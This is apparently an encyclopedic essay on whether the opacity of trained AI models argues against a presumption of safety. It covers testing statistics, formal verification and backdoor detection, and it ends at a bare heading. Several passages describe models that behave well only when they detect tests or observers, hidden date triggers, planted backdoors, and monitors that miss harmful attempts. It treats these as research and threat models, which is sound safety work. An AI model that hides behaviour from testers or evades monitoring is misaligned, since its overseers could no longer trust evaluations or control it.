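# Opacity of trained AI models as a reason to deny them a presumption of safety

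## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The large AI models behind chatbots and coding agents are neural networks, which are very long mathematical formulas whose numbers a computer has set by repeatedly correcting them against examples. Developers have all of these numbers but cannot fully explain what a model has learned or why it acts as it does. Researchers call this opacity. Some researchers and policy advocates argue that if nobody can check a model's safety by looking inside it, then months of testing or use without serious harm show little, and the developer should have to demonstrate safety before building or releasing the model. They reject what lawyers would call a presumption of safety, a default under which a developer may go ahead unless someone shows that the model is dangerous.

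### How a network comes to behave as it does

In ordinary software a programmer writes down the behaviour. If a bank's program refuses a withdrawal larger than the balance, some line of code orders the refusal, and an auditor can find that line. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, works differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, describe a system of simple units arranged in layers, in which each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, write the whole thing as one formula:

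O = φ( … φ( φ( X · W₁ ) · W₂ ) … · Wₖ )

Here X is the input turned into numbers, each W is a table of weights for one layer, φ is a fixed function that determines how strongly a unit passes on its signal, and O is the output, such as the next word of a reply. The developer chooses the structure of the formula, and training sets the weights.

A network with a single weight shows how training works. Suppose it multiplies its input by w, the developer wants the output 6 for the input 2, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The training program calculates the slope of the squared error with respect to w, which is −16, and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6, and the output becomes 5.2. Another round takes w to 2.92, and further rounds bring it as close to 3 as desired. Nobody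 wrote "triple the input" in the program, but anyone can read that rule from the finished weight.

Nobody can do the same with trillions of weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model of that name has 2.8 trillion parameters. Such models first train on billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine them, partly by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. If the finished model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal comes from the weights, not from a line of code telling it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues explain that networks represent information in such a distributed way that researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Knowing the training target is not enough to predict the model's behaviour either, because the target captures only part of what the developer wants. Predicting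 the next word, for example, is related to being helpful and accurate, but the two can diverge.

### Opacity, restricted access and unpredictability

People use "black box" for two problems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to understand from functions whose owners will not disclose them. Her example of the second is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input, but a model of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Outsiders cannot examine COMPAS because its owner restricts access, an obstacle that disclosure removes.

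Disclosure does not remove opacity. Anyone may download the full weights of Kimi K3, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists its specific training datasets as undisclosed. A person who has downloaded all 2.8 trillion parameters still has to work out what they mean. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues more generally that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal the causal pathway behind a particular output. Stanovsky and colleagues add that the disclosures the European Union's AI Act requires are useful for oversight but do not resolve this difficulty.

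*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because organisations choose their algorithms and may find an inscrutable one convenient for avoiding accountability. Readable alternatives often perform nearly as well. This objection is strong for tools like COMPAS, and Rudin's comparison supports it. It is weaker for general-purpose language models, for which nobody has produced a three-rule substitute. But their developers still chose to build an opaque product, which is some reason to ask them, and not the public, to deal with the consequences.

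A model is unpredictable if people cannot say, before training or before use, what it will be able or inclined to do. Unpredictability and opacity can occur separately, since a person might predict a system's behavior well without understanding the system, or understand a finished model whose behavior nobody had foreseen.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, these ideas yield the following argument.

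1. No one can fully read what the model has learned.
2. No one can forecast everything it can do.
3. So a clean record, meaning a history of tests or use with no serious harm observed, is compatible with serious hidden hazards.
4. So the record gives little assurance that the model is safe.
5. So the model should count as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims about the present state of a science, and they could become false. Researchers can already read parts of some networks, so the word "fully" matters a good deal. Bengio and colleagues support the more limited claim that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They also report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes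 a practical consequence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case traditionally starts from a complete list of hazards, but nobody can draw up that list beforehand for AI, because some capabilities and risks come to light only in tests that resemble real use.

Steps 3 and 4 concern inference, and one is easier to defend than the other. It is easy to show that a clean record is compatible with a hidden hazard. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on three dangerous requests and three harmless ones. The toy refuses all the dangerous ones and passes. But every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no harmless one does, so the toy may have learned only to refuse sentences containing "help". If so, it will give bomb instructions to a child who asks for them without using that word.

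However, a bridge's clean record is also compatible with a crack that no inspector has found, and people still drive across. A model's clean record gives "little assurance" only if a hazardous model would quite likely have produced the same record. Stanovsky and colleagues defend a similar claim by comparing AI tests with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will protect them at 30, because force equals mass times acceleration and the slower crash involves less force. Physics lets engineers apply the result of a staged crash to crashes they haven't tested. No comparable theory links a model's answers on a benchmark to its answers elsewhere, so the paper concludes that no benchmark of any size can be known to indicate future behaviour. This conclusion is too strong, because a random sample of real conversations supports an estimate about further conversations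 of the same kind without any causal theory. The argument is strongest where future use will differ from the test, or where the harm is too rare to turn up in a sample.

AlphaFold 2, a deep learning model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a harder case for the argument. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and where researchers have compared them with data, a high fraction were highly accurate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) thinks it fair to say that this track record justifies belief in the next prediction. If so, a track record alone can justify trust in an opaque system. But AlphaFold 2 does only one kind of task, and laboratory data can expose its mistakes, whereas a general-purpose model receives requests of every kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has also become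 more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the assumption that behaviour in one predicts behaviour in the other. Opacity alone therefore does not make a track record worthless, but the record's value depends on how closely past cases resemble future ones and on whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

Step 5 is a value judgement about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, and no measurement of a network could establish it.

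### Where the argument comes from

The fullest statement is in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that developers of high-risk AI must show regulators that certain risks lie below set limits before they proceed. As an illustration, the paper suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. It models the proposal on nuclear power and other industries in which the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence or lose.

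Wasil and colleagues write that poor understanding of some aspect of a system is itself a source of risk, a principle for which they cite the International Organization for Standardization. They think it matters most for events that are rare, hard to predict and enormous in their effects. Poor understanding widens the range of dangers that engineers have to take seriously and deprives them of the means to catch a fault early, although it does not make the model itself more dangerous. In one example, two models produce identical outputs on every test, but one always follows its developer's instructions and the other does so only when it infers that someone is paying attention. Given only those test results, engineers would have to examine the models' internals to tell them apart.

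The argument draws on the physicist Richard Feynman's analysis of the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, examined how NASA had convinced itself that it could keep flying. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded some rings and blown past them, but the Shuttle had returned safely. Officials observed that the erosion on one flight had gone only a third of a radius deep, whereas in an experiment a ring had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. The fact that the danger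 had not yet led to catastrophe, he wrote, was "no guarantee that it will not the next time, unless it is completely understood."

The passage fits the AI argument less well than the quotation suggests. The Shuttle's record was full of warnings, and Feynman's complaint was that officials reinterpreted them as reassurance. He had no general objection to learning from experience. If the chance of failure were not very small, he wrote, flights would show troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of trials, and he criticised NASA for ignoring such history. He also estimated the main engines' failure rate from their record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and he guessed at one more surprise in the next 250,000, or about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

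Richard Feynman's remarks on the Space Shuttle's main engines support the AI argument better than the O-rings do. Engineers usually build an engine from the bottom up, testing materials, then parts, then assemblies, so they learn how each piece fails. NASA designed and put together the Shuttle's main engine all at once, and when cracks appeared in the turbine blades, nobody could readily say why. "Without detailed understanding, confidence can not be attained," Feynman concluded. A trained network is a more extreme case because it has no parts that anyone designed and tested separately beforehand.

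The political version of the argument is slightly older. In *Taking control*, a proposal first written for the United Kingdom's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) attacked the voluntary policies under which AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities as they scale them up. He argued that such policies presume AI is safe until proven otherwise and leave auditors to find the danger. He wanted to reverse that presumption for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Their developers would have to show that the systems are "safe, well-understood, and controllable", for example with evidence of how a model reaches its conclusions. He conceded that AI experts do not know how to show this. Until they learn, the requirement would in effect prohibit the models it covers.

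### A weak conclusion and a strong one

If steps 1 to 4 are sound, they remove the presumption of safety but don't settle what should replace it. The weaker conclusion is that there should be no presumption either way. A developer would not be entitled to release a model just because it has a clean record, nor would a regulator be entitled to stop the release just because the model is opaque. Miotti draws the stronger conclusion, stated in step 5, that models should be presumed dangerous.

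A recent restatement of the argument from understanding fits the weak version. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can make a well-justified decision to deploy a frontier model, or not to deploy it, without sufficient understanding. This standard is easier to meet than a full understanding of the network, because decision-makers may rely on simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. The paper also says they should record what they still don't understand and whether it matters.

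Even with no presumption about whether a model is safe, somebody must decide whether to make it available while the question is open. Moving from the weak conclusion to the strong one therefore requires the premise that releasing a dangerous model is worse than withholding a safe one. That is plausible for some harms, especially irreversible ones, and developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. It is much less obvious for a homework helper. Bengio and colleagues describe the same tension as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. There are also options besides simply releasing or withholding a model. Stanovsky and colleagues, who accept most of the premises, recommend human approval of a model's decisions in high-risk uses and explicit warnings about possible failures in low-risk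 ones.

Different parts of the argument need different kinds of evidence. Measurements of how much of a network researchers can read, along with developers' inspections before release, test the claim that nobody can fully read a model. Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes test the claim about prediction. How much assurance a clean record gives depends on statistics, what mathematicians can prove about a trained network, whether inspectors find flaws that researchers plant in experiments, and what has happened with models in operation. The final step is a value judgement, and the useful precedents for it are how regulators have treated drugs and other products that nobody fully understood, and where existing AI rules place the burden of proof.

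## Statistics: how much a clean record can show

Suppose a model answers n test prompts without a serious failure. If every prompt has the same chance p of causing one, and the prompts are independent of each other, the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a clean run became surprising, and they usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

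Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 trials it is about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. The limit means only that a higher rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time.

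To support a claim that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trials, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single copy of a chatbot, at one reply per second, would finish them in about three and a half days. Testing is much harder in aviation, where critical equipment in civil airliners is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Supporting that claim would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 342,000 years for a single unit, or 342 years for a thousand units running side by side.

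The aviation figure is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if the figure is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Software that nobody could test for long enough

Engineers faced this problem long before large language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. If the computer only just met this requirement, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

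The two NASA researchers then looked for ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough to fly, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. AI developers who train away the bad behaviour they observe should expect a similar pattern, with the common failures disappearing first.

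Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident an observer should be after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a program surviving another s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 1% chance of running for another 99,000. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting out more confident. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to be 50% confident of another million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less believed the program could run that long before the test began.

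Software can still be very reliable. Bell's American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learn of such reliability only after using a product for a long time. Aviation's software guidelines therefore dropped numerical targets and called for good engineering practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

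### Which assumptions hold for general-purpose models

The rule of three depends on several assumptions, and they fail to different degrees for general-purpose AI models.

The test cases have to be representative of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. A flight computer has one job, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks that its testers never considered, and some of them search for prompts that make it misbehave. An attacker who knows a prompt that triggers a failure can cause that failure almost every time, even if only one ordinary prompt in ten million would trigger it.

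The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer generates 300,000 test prompts by filling in 300 templates with different names and places. If the template largely determines whether the model fails, the developer has run something closer to 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000.

For a clean record to remain good evidence, the system has to stay the same. A published set of weights can stay fixed, but companies often retrain their models, rewrite the standing instructions or connect new tools, and each change weakens the link to the earlier record. Earlier models' records support confidence in a new model only if it resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good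 models would justify a 6 in 7 chance that the sixth is good, and even that assumes all six are alike in the ways that matter.

Finally, the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. Ordinary software easily meets this condition. Some AI models can tell tests from real use, and running more tests doesn't correct for that. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it could pass 300,000 tests and still behave badly in real use.

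A clean record is also informative only if somebody would have noticed the failures. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the procedure for judging outputs had become more important. If an automated grader overlooks 30% of failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 3/n to about 4.3/n. But if it never recognises a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle security hole in working code, a clean result sets no limit on the rate of such failures.

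Developers can fix some of these defects by sampling real conversations after release, much as a drug trial measures outcomes in patients, but by then the public is already using the model.

### A catastrophe is not a frequency

Wasil and colleagues suggest an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for certain major risks, but 300,000 clean trials could not confirm that a model meets it. They apply the limit to whole events, such as AI systems escaping human control with catastrophic results, and suggest looser limits for others, such as 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They list these limits without a period of time, whereas aviation's limit is per hour. A developer releases a model into only one world, so nobody can observe 300,000 separate releases and count the catastrophes. Clean answers to 300,000 prompts limit the chance of a bad answer per prompt, which is a different quantity.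 At a rate of 1 bad answer per 100,000 prompts, a service that handles 10 million prompts a day would still give 100 bad answers a day, and working out whether any of them could lead to a catastrophe would take further assumptions.

Engineers estimate the chance of an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps, measuring the probability of each step and multiplying the results. The estimate depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two fail together. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. They also cite an experiment in which programmers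 wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

A developer risks the same mistake when multiplying the chance that a model attempts something harmful by the chance that a monitoring system misses it. The monitor may well do worst when the model attempts harm, and testing the model and the monitor separately would not reveal this.

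### How far a clean record should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to reason about a single model with a possible hidden hazard. Suppose that before any testing an observer puts the chance of a hazard at 10%. Suppose also that a hazard would have had a 5% chance of showing itself by now, and that a model without one always produces a clean record. The probability that the hazard is there despite the clean record is

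(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.5%.

The record has hardly changed anything. If the hazard had a 90% chance of appearing by now, 0.10 replaces 0.95 in the formula and the answer is 1.1%. Nothing went wrong in either period, but the two records differ in exposure, meaning how much opportunity the hazard has had to appear.

The following figures show how exposure builds up for a hazard that one conversation in a million would trigger, again starting from 10%.

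| Clean conversations | Chance that the hazard would have shown | Remaining probability of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 51,000 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 2.3 million | 90% | 1.1% |
| 9.3 million | 99.99% | 0.001% |

A clean record is therefore some evidence of safety if the hazard had some chance of showing and somebody would have noticed it. That evidence can become very strong, since a popular chatbot may have 9.3 million conversations within days. But the table assumes that the observer knows the trigger rate. If the trigger is a situation that hasn't yet arisen, such as access to a bank's payment system or a future date, the top row applies however many conversations the model has had.

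The fourth step of the argument from opacity, that a clean record gives little assurance, therefore holds for some hazards but not for others. Anyone who relies on that step needs to name a hazard and explain why past use would probably not have exposed it, and anyone who relies on the clean record needs to explain why past use would have. The starting figure of 10% also needs a defence, because it does not come from a test, and people who start at 50% or 0.1% will draw different conclusions from the same record.

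### What reading the system would add

The same statistical limits applied to the programs that both Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had in mind, even though engineers could read every line of them. The rule of three doesn't depend on what is inside the system. Opacity is therefore not the reason that testing can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, and making a model readable would not by itself solve the problem.

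A readable system offers evidence besides the test record. Littlewood and Strigini list the kinds that engineers use to justify a confident starting belief. A well-established theory may predict how the design behaves. The designers may have kept the design simple, or made only small changes to one that people already trust. A mechanical engineer can build a part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet, because strength varies smoothly with stress. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a design has a certain property.

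They found that these sources helped less with complex software than one might hope. Small changes in input can have large effects on a program, so safety margins rarely apply. A proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none that did. By 2011 proof tools had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Combining all the evidence let engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

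Their later paper describes another benefit, which bears more directly on AI. Inspection and proof are better evidence of whether a program contains a relevant fault than of how often it fails. The authors call the probability that it contains none the "probability of perfection". An engineer who is 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault can put the chance of a dangerous failure at no more than 1% over the program's whole life. A low failure rate gives less assurance over longer periods, because the chance of at least one failure keeps growing. In the Bayesian example, a reliable inspection would lower the 10% directly, without waiting for the hazard's trigger to occur. It could also reveal the trigger, so that testers could try it. If a model is too opaque for such an inspection, testers have to rely mainly on exposure, which is weakest for rare triggers and for situations that have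 not yet arisen.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, has investigated whether a network's internals can replace some of the missing trials. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a model that silently checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves well unless it is, in which case it does something completely different. Testers could show the model newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model may detect that the details don't fit. Someone who could follow the model's calculation might find the branch that checks the year and remove it. Even without finding the branch, it would help to have an algorithm that could estimate, from the network's structure, how likely the bad behaviour is somewhere in a large family of varied articles. Testers could write that family without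 knowing which articles would be convincing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early versions of such algorithms on three small transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, with one, two and four layers. A program generated the inputs by picking tokens (words or pieces of words) independently at random, using eight recipes. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranks one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose target tokens whose true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they knew from running each model on more than 4 billion inputs. Each algorithm could use only as much computation as about 100,000 model runs, so plain sampling would usually have found no instance of the event.

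Two of the algorithms used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that make the target more likely, sampled from a mixture rich in them, and corrected for the enrichment. If a triggering input is 100,000 times as common in the enriched mixture as in the real one, each hit counts as 1/100,000 of a hit. A third algorithm used the network's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output. It split the final layer's activations for each input into a part that makes the target more likely and a remainder, then paired every such part with every remainder. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. A fourth, simpler algorithm fitted a bell curve to the activations.

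Importance sampling, which searches over inputs, gave the best results. The pairing method, which looks inside the model, came second but still did much better than plain sampling. The researchers hoped that, in the long run, looking inside would work better than searching over inputs.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes that ranking less certain. Parulekar and Liu used the same models and found that importance sampling often missed the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero. The original scoring had avoided this problem by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The pairing method never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu proposed another method, which works on activations and approaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that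 come closest to producing the target, generates variations on them, and repeats. The probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, so nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each give an estimate of one in a billion.

The new method was less biased than pairing, but its errors varied more from one target to another. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, the new method did better on two of the three models and roughly as well on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, as a safety audit might, pairing did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates do not certify a model as safe and that nobody has tested the method at the scale of modern models. Some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text.

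Other researchers have reduced the amount of sampling needed for harms they can already name. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, start from a known direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. They shift the activations along it to make the model less safe, take 1,000 replies to each query and correct for the shift. Their estimates generally agree with those from brute-force sampling, so a little knowledge of the internals can replace a great many trials. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a way to extrapolate from a less safety-trained variant of the same model, in which the harmful behaviour is common. A thirtyfold reduction would cut 300,000 trials to 10,000, provided that the trend continues all the way to the safer model. Neither method searches for kinds of harm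 the testers have not thought of.

The probability of a rare output can sometimes be estimated without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple layered networks with randomly set weights. Its algorithm starts with a statistical description of all the inputs, including their averages, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes that description. In one test, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. That many samples could detect only outputs about 100 times more common.

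However, the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Training gives a network structure that an algorithm of this kind would have to find and use. Hilton and his colleagues conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that reasons from the network's mechanism can do so at least as well, but they have not shown this for realistic transformers. Even if the conjecture is true, someone may first have to point out the relevant structure, such as a hidden trigger. The method that might make up for missing trials would then depend on knowledge that we currently lack because trained models are opaque.

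## Mathematics: what can and cannot be proved about a trained network

Nobody can fully understand today's large models. More research could change that, but if full understanding is mathematically impossible, a rule that developers must prove their models safe would amount to a permanent ban.

Formal verification is the most demanding way to check a system. It means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, rather than testing a sample of inputs, so the statistical limits on testing do not apply.

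### A proof for a network with two units

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Take a network with one input x, two such units a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

y = a − b

Suppose the network approves a loan application if y is above zero. An applicant with x = 1 gets y = 1 and is successful. The property to prove is that the network would still approve if x changed by up to 0.2 in either direction. Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many numbers between 0.8 and 1.2. But each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed combination of on and off the formula for y is a straight line. Unit a is on whenever x is above 0.5, so it is on throughout the range. Unit b is on below 1 and off above it, which leaves two cases:

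- Between 0.8 and 1, y = (2x − 1) − (1 − x) = 3x − 2. Its lowest value is 0.4, at x = 0.8.
- Between 1 and 1.2, y = 2x − 1, which is never less than 1.

Since y is positive in both cases, the network approves every application in the range. If the permitted change were 0.4, the range would begin at 0.6, where y is −0.2, and the verifier would find a counterexample instead of a proof.

Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. Each unit can be on or off, so n units have 2ⁿ combinations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a verifier may have to solve a separate linear problem for each combination, which for 300 units means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample once it is found, but a method that always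 quickly determined whether one exists would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids many of the cases. It first ignores the on-off rule and solves only the linear part of the problem. The solution often shows that some units can only be on or only be off, like unit a above. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Reluplex then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time, and splits a unit into an "on" problem and an "off" problem when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to verify properties of ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each.

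NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and ACAS Xu shows that a useful network can be much easier to verify. Researchers are still extending the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, applies it to the convolutional networks used for images. But a collision-avoidance network with 300 units is far smaller than a language model with trillions of weights. The property is also harder to state for language, since adding "not" to a request may be a small change to the text but should change the answer.

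### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

People who think opacity is permanent sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The proof relies on programs that may run forever. An algorithm that could decide a nontrivial property could also decide whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

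A fixed network that calculates one output from an input of limited length always stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. With 100,000 different tokens and prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. No computer will ever get through them, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which a cleverer method might reduce. Even if the inputs can take any value in a range, a ReLU network with n units has a finite number of cases to check, at most 2ⁿ, because each unit is either on or off.

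The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs and has unlimited storage, because such a system could carry out any computation. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every system. It applies equally to ordinary software, but engineers regularly prove properties of particular programs.

### Hidden behaviour, and the discoveries of 2026

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection would find. So no efficient inspection can be guaranteed to catch every planted fault in every network. But the result concerns deliberate sabotage, and it does not show that ordinary training by an honest developer produces anything as hard to find.

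Later work narrows the result further. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. For the attack to succeed, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the procedure and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger and may not know where to find them.

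*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier job of judging whether one particular input sets off a backdoor. It assumes that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender with unlimited computing time can then use random examples to predict how the unmodified model would have handled the input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and compares the result with the model's actual output. This works reliably if the fraction of inputs that the attacker changed is much smaller than 1/d, where d measures the flexibility of the family of models as the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch by this method, although they are harder to find by testing. For defenders with realistic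 limits on computing time, the paper gives an efficient defence for decision trees when inputs are uniformly random, but shows under cryptographic assumptions that there is none for circuits in general.

Several of these results assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and in late 2026 AI systems overturned some beliefs of that kind. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, and states that every algorithm for this problem needs time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

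Network verification is still NP-complete, because that result does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis. Claims that verification must take exponential time in the worst case lose support if they assumed the hypothesis. They may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out about such consequences generally in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow adds that OpenAI's new algorithm does not help with problems such as the Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Network verification would also need a translation. The saving is small in any case. The algorithm's exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which is still about 0.84n for a trillion variables, using base-2 logarithms and leaving aside an unknown constant factor.

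The other discovery concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that cryptographers use to build codes. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattices with algebraic structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on unstructured lattices.

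Goldwasser and colleagues have two results about inspectors who can see all the weights. One assumes that general lattice problems are hard, so it appears to survive. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted cluster in a random network of points, an assumption separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their result about inspectors who can only query the model needs secure digital signatures, and some signature schemes do not use lattices. The impossibility result for circuits uses a stronger assumption, which neither discovery directly refutes. Still, the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lasted 27 years, so the belief that some problem is hard is now a weaker reason to call opacity permanent.

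### Better understanding makes proofs shorter

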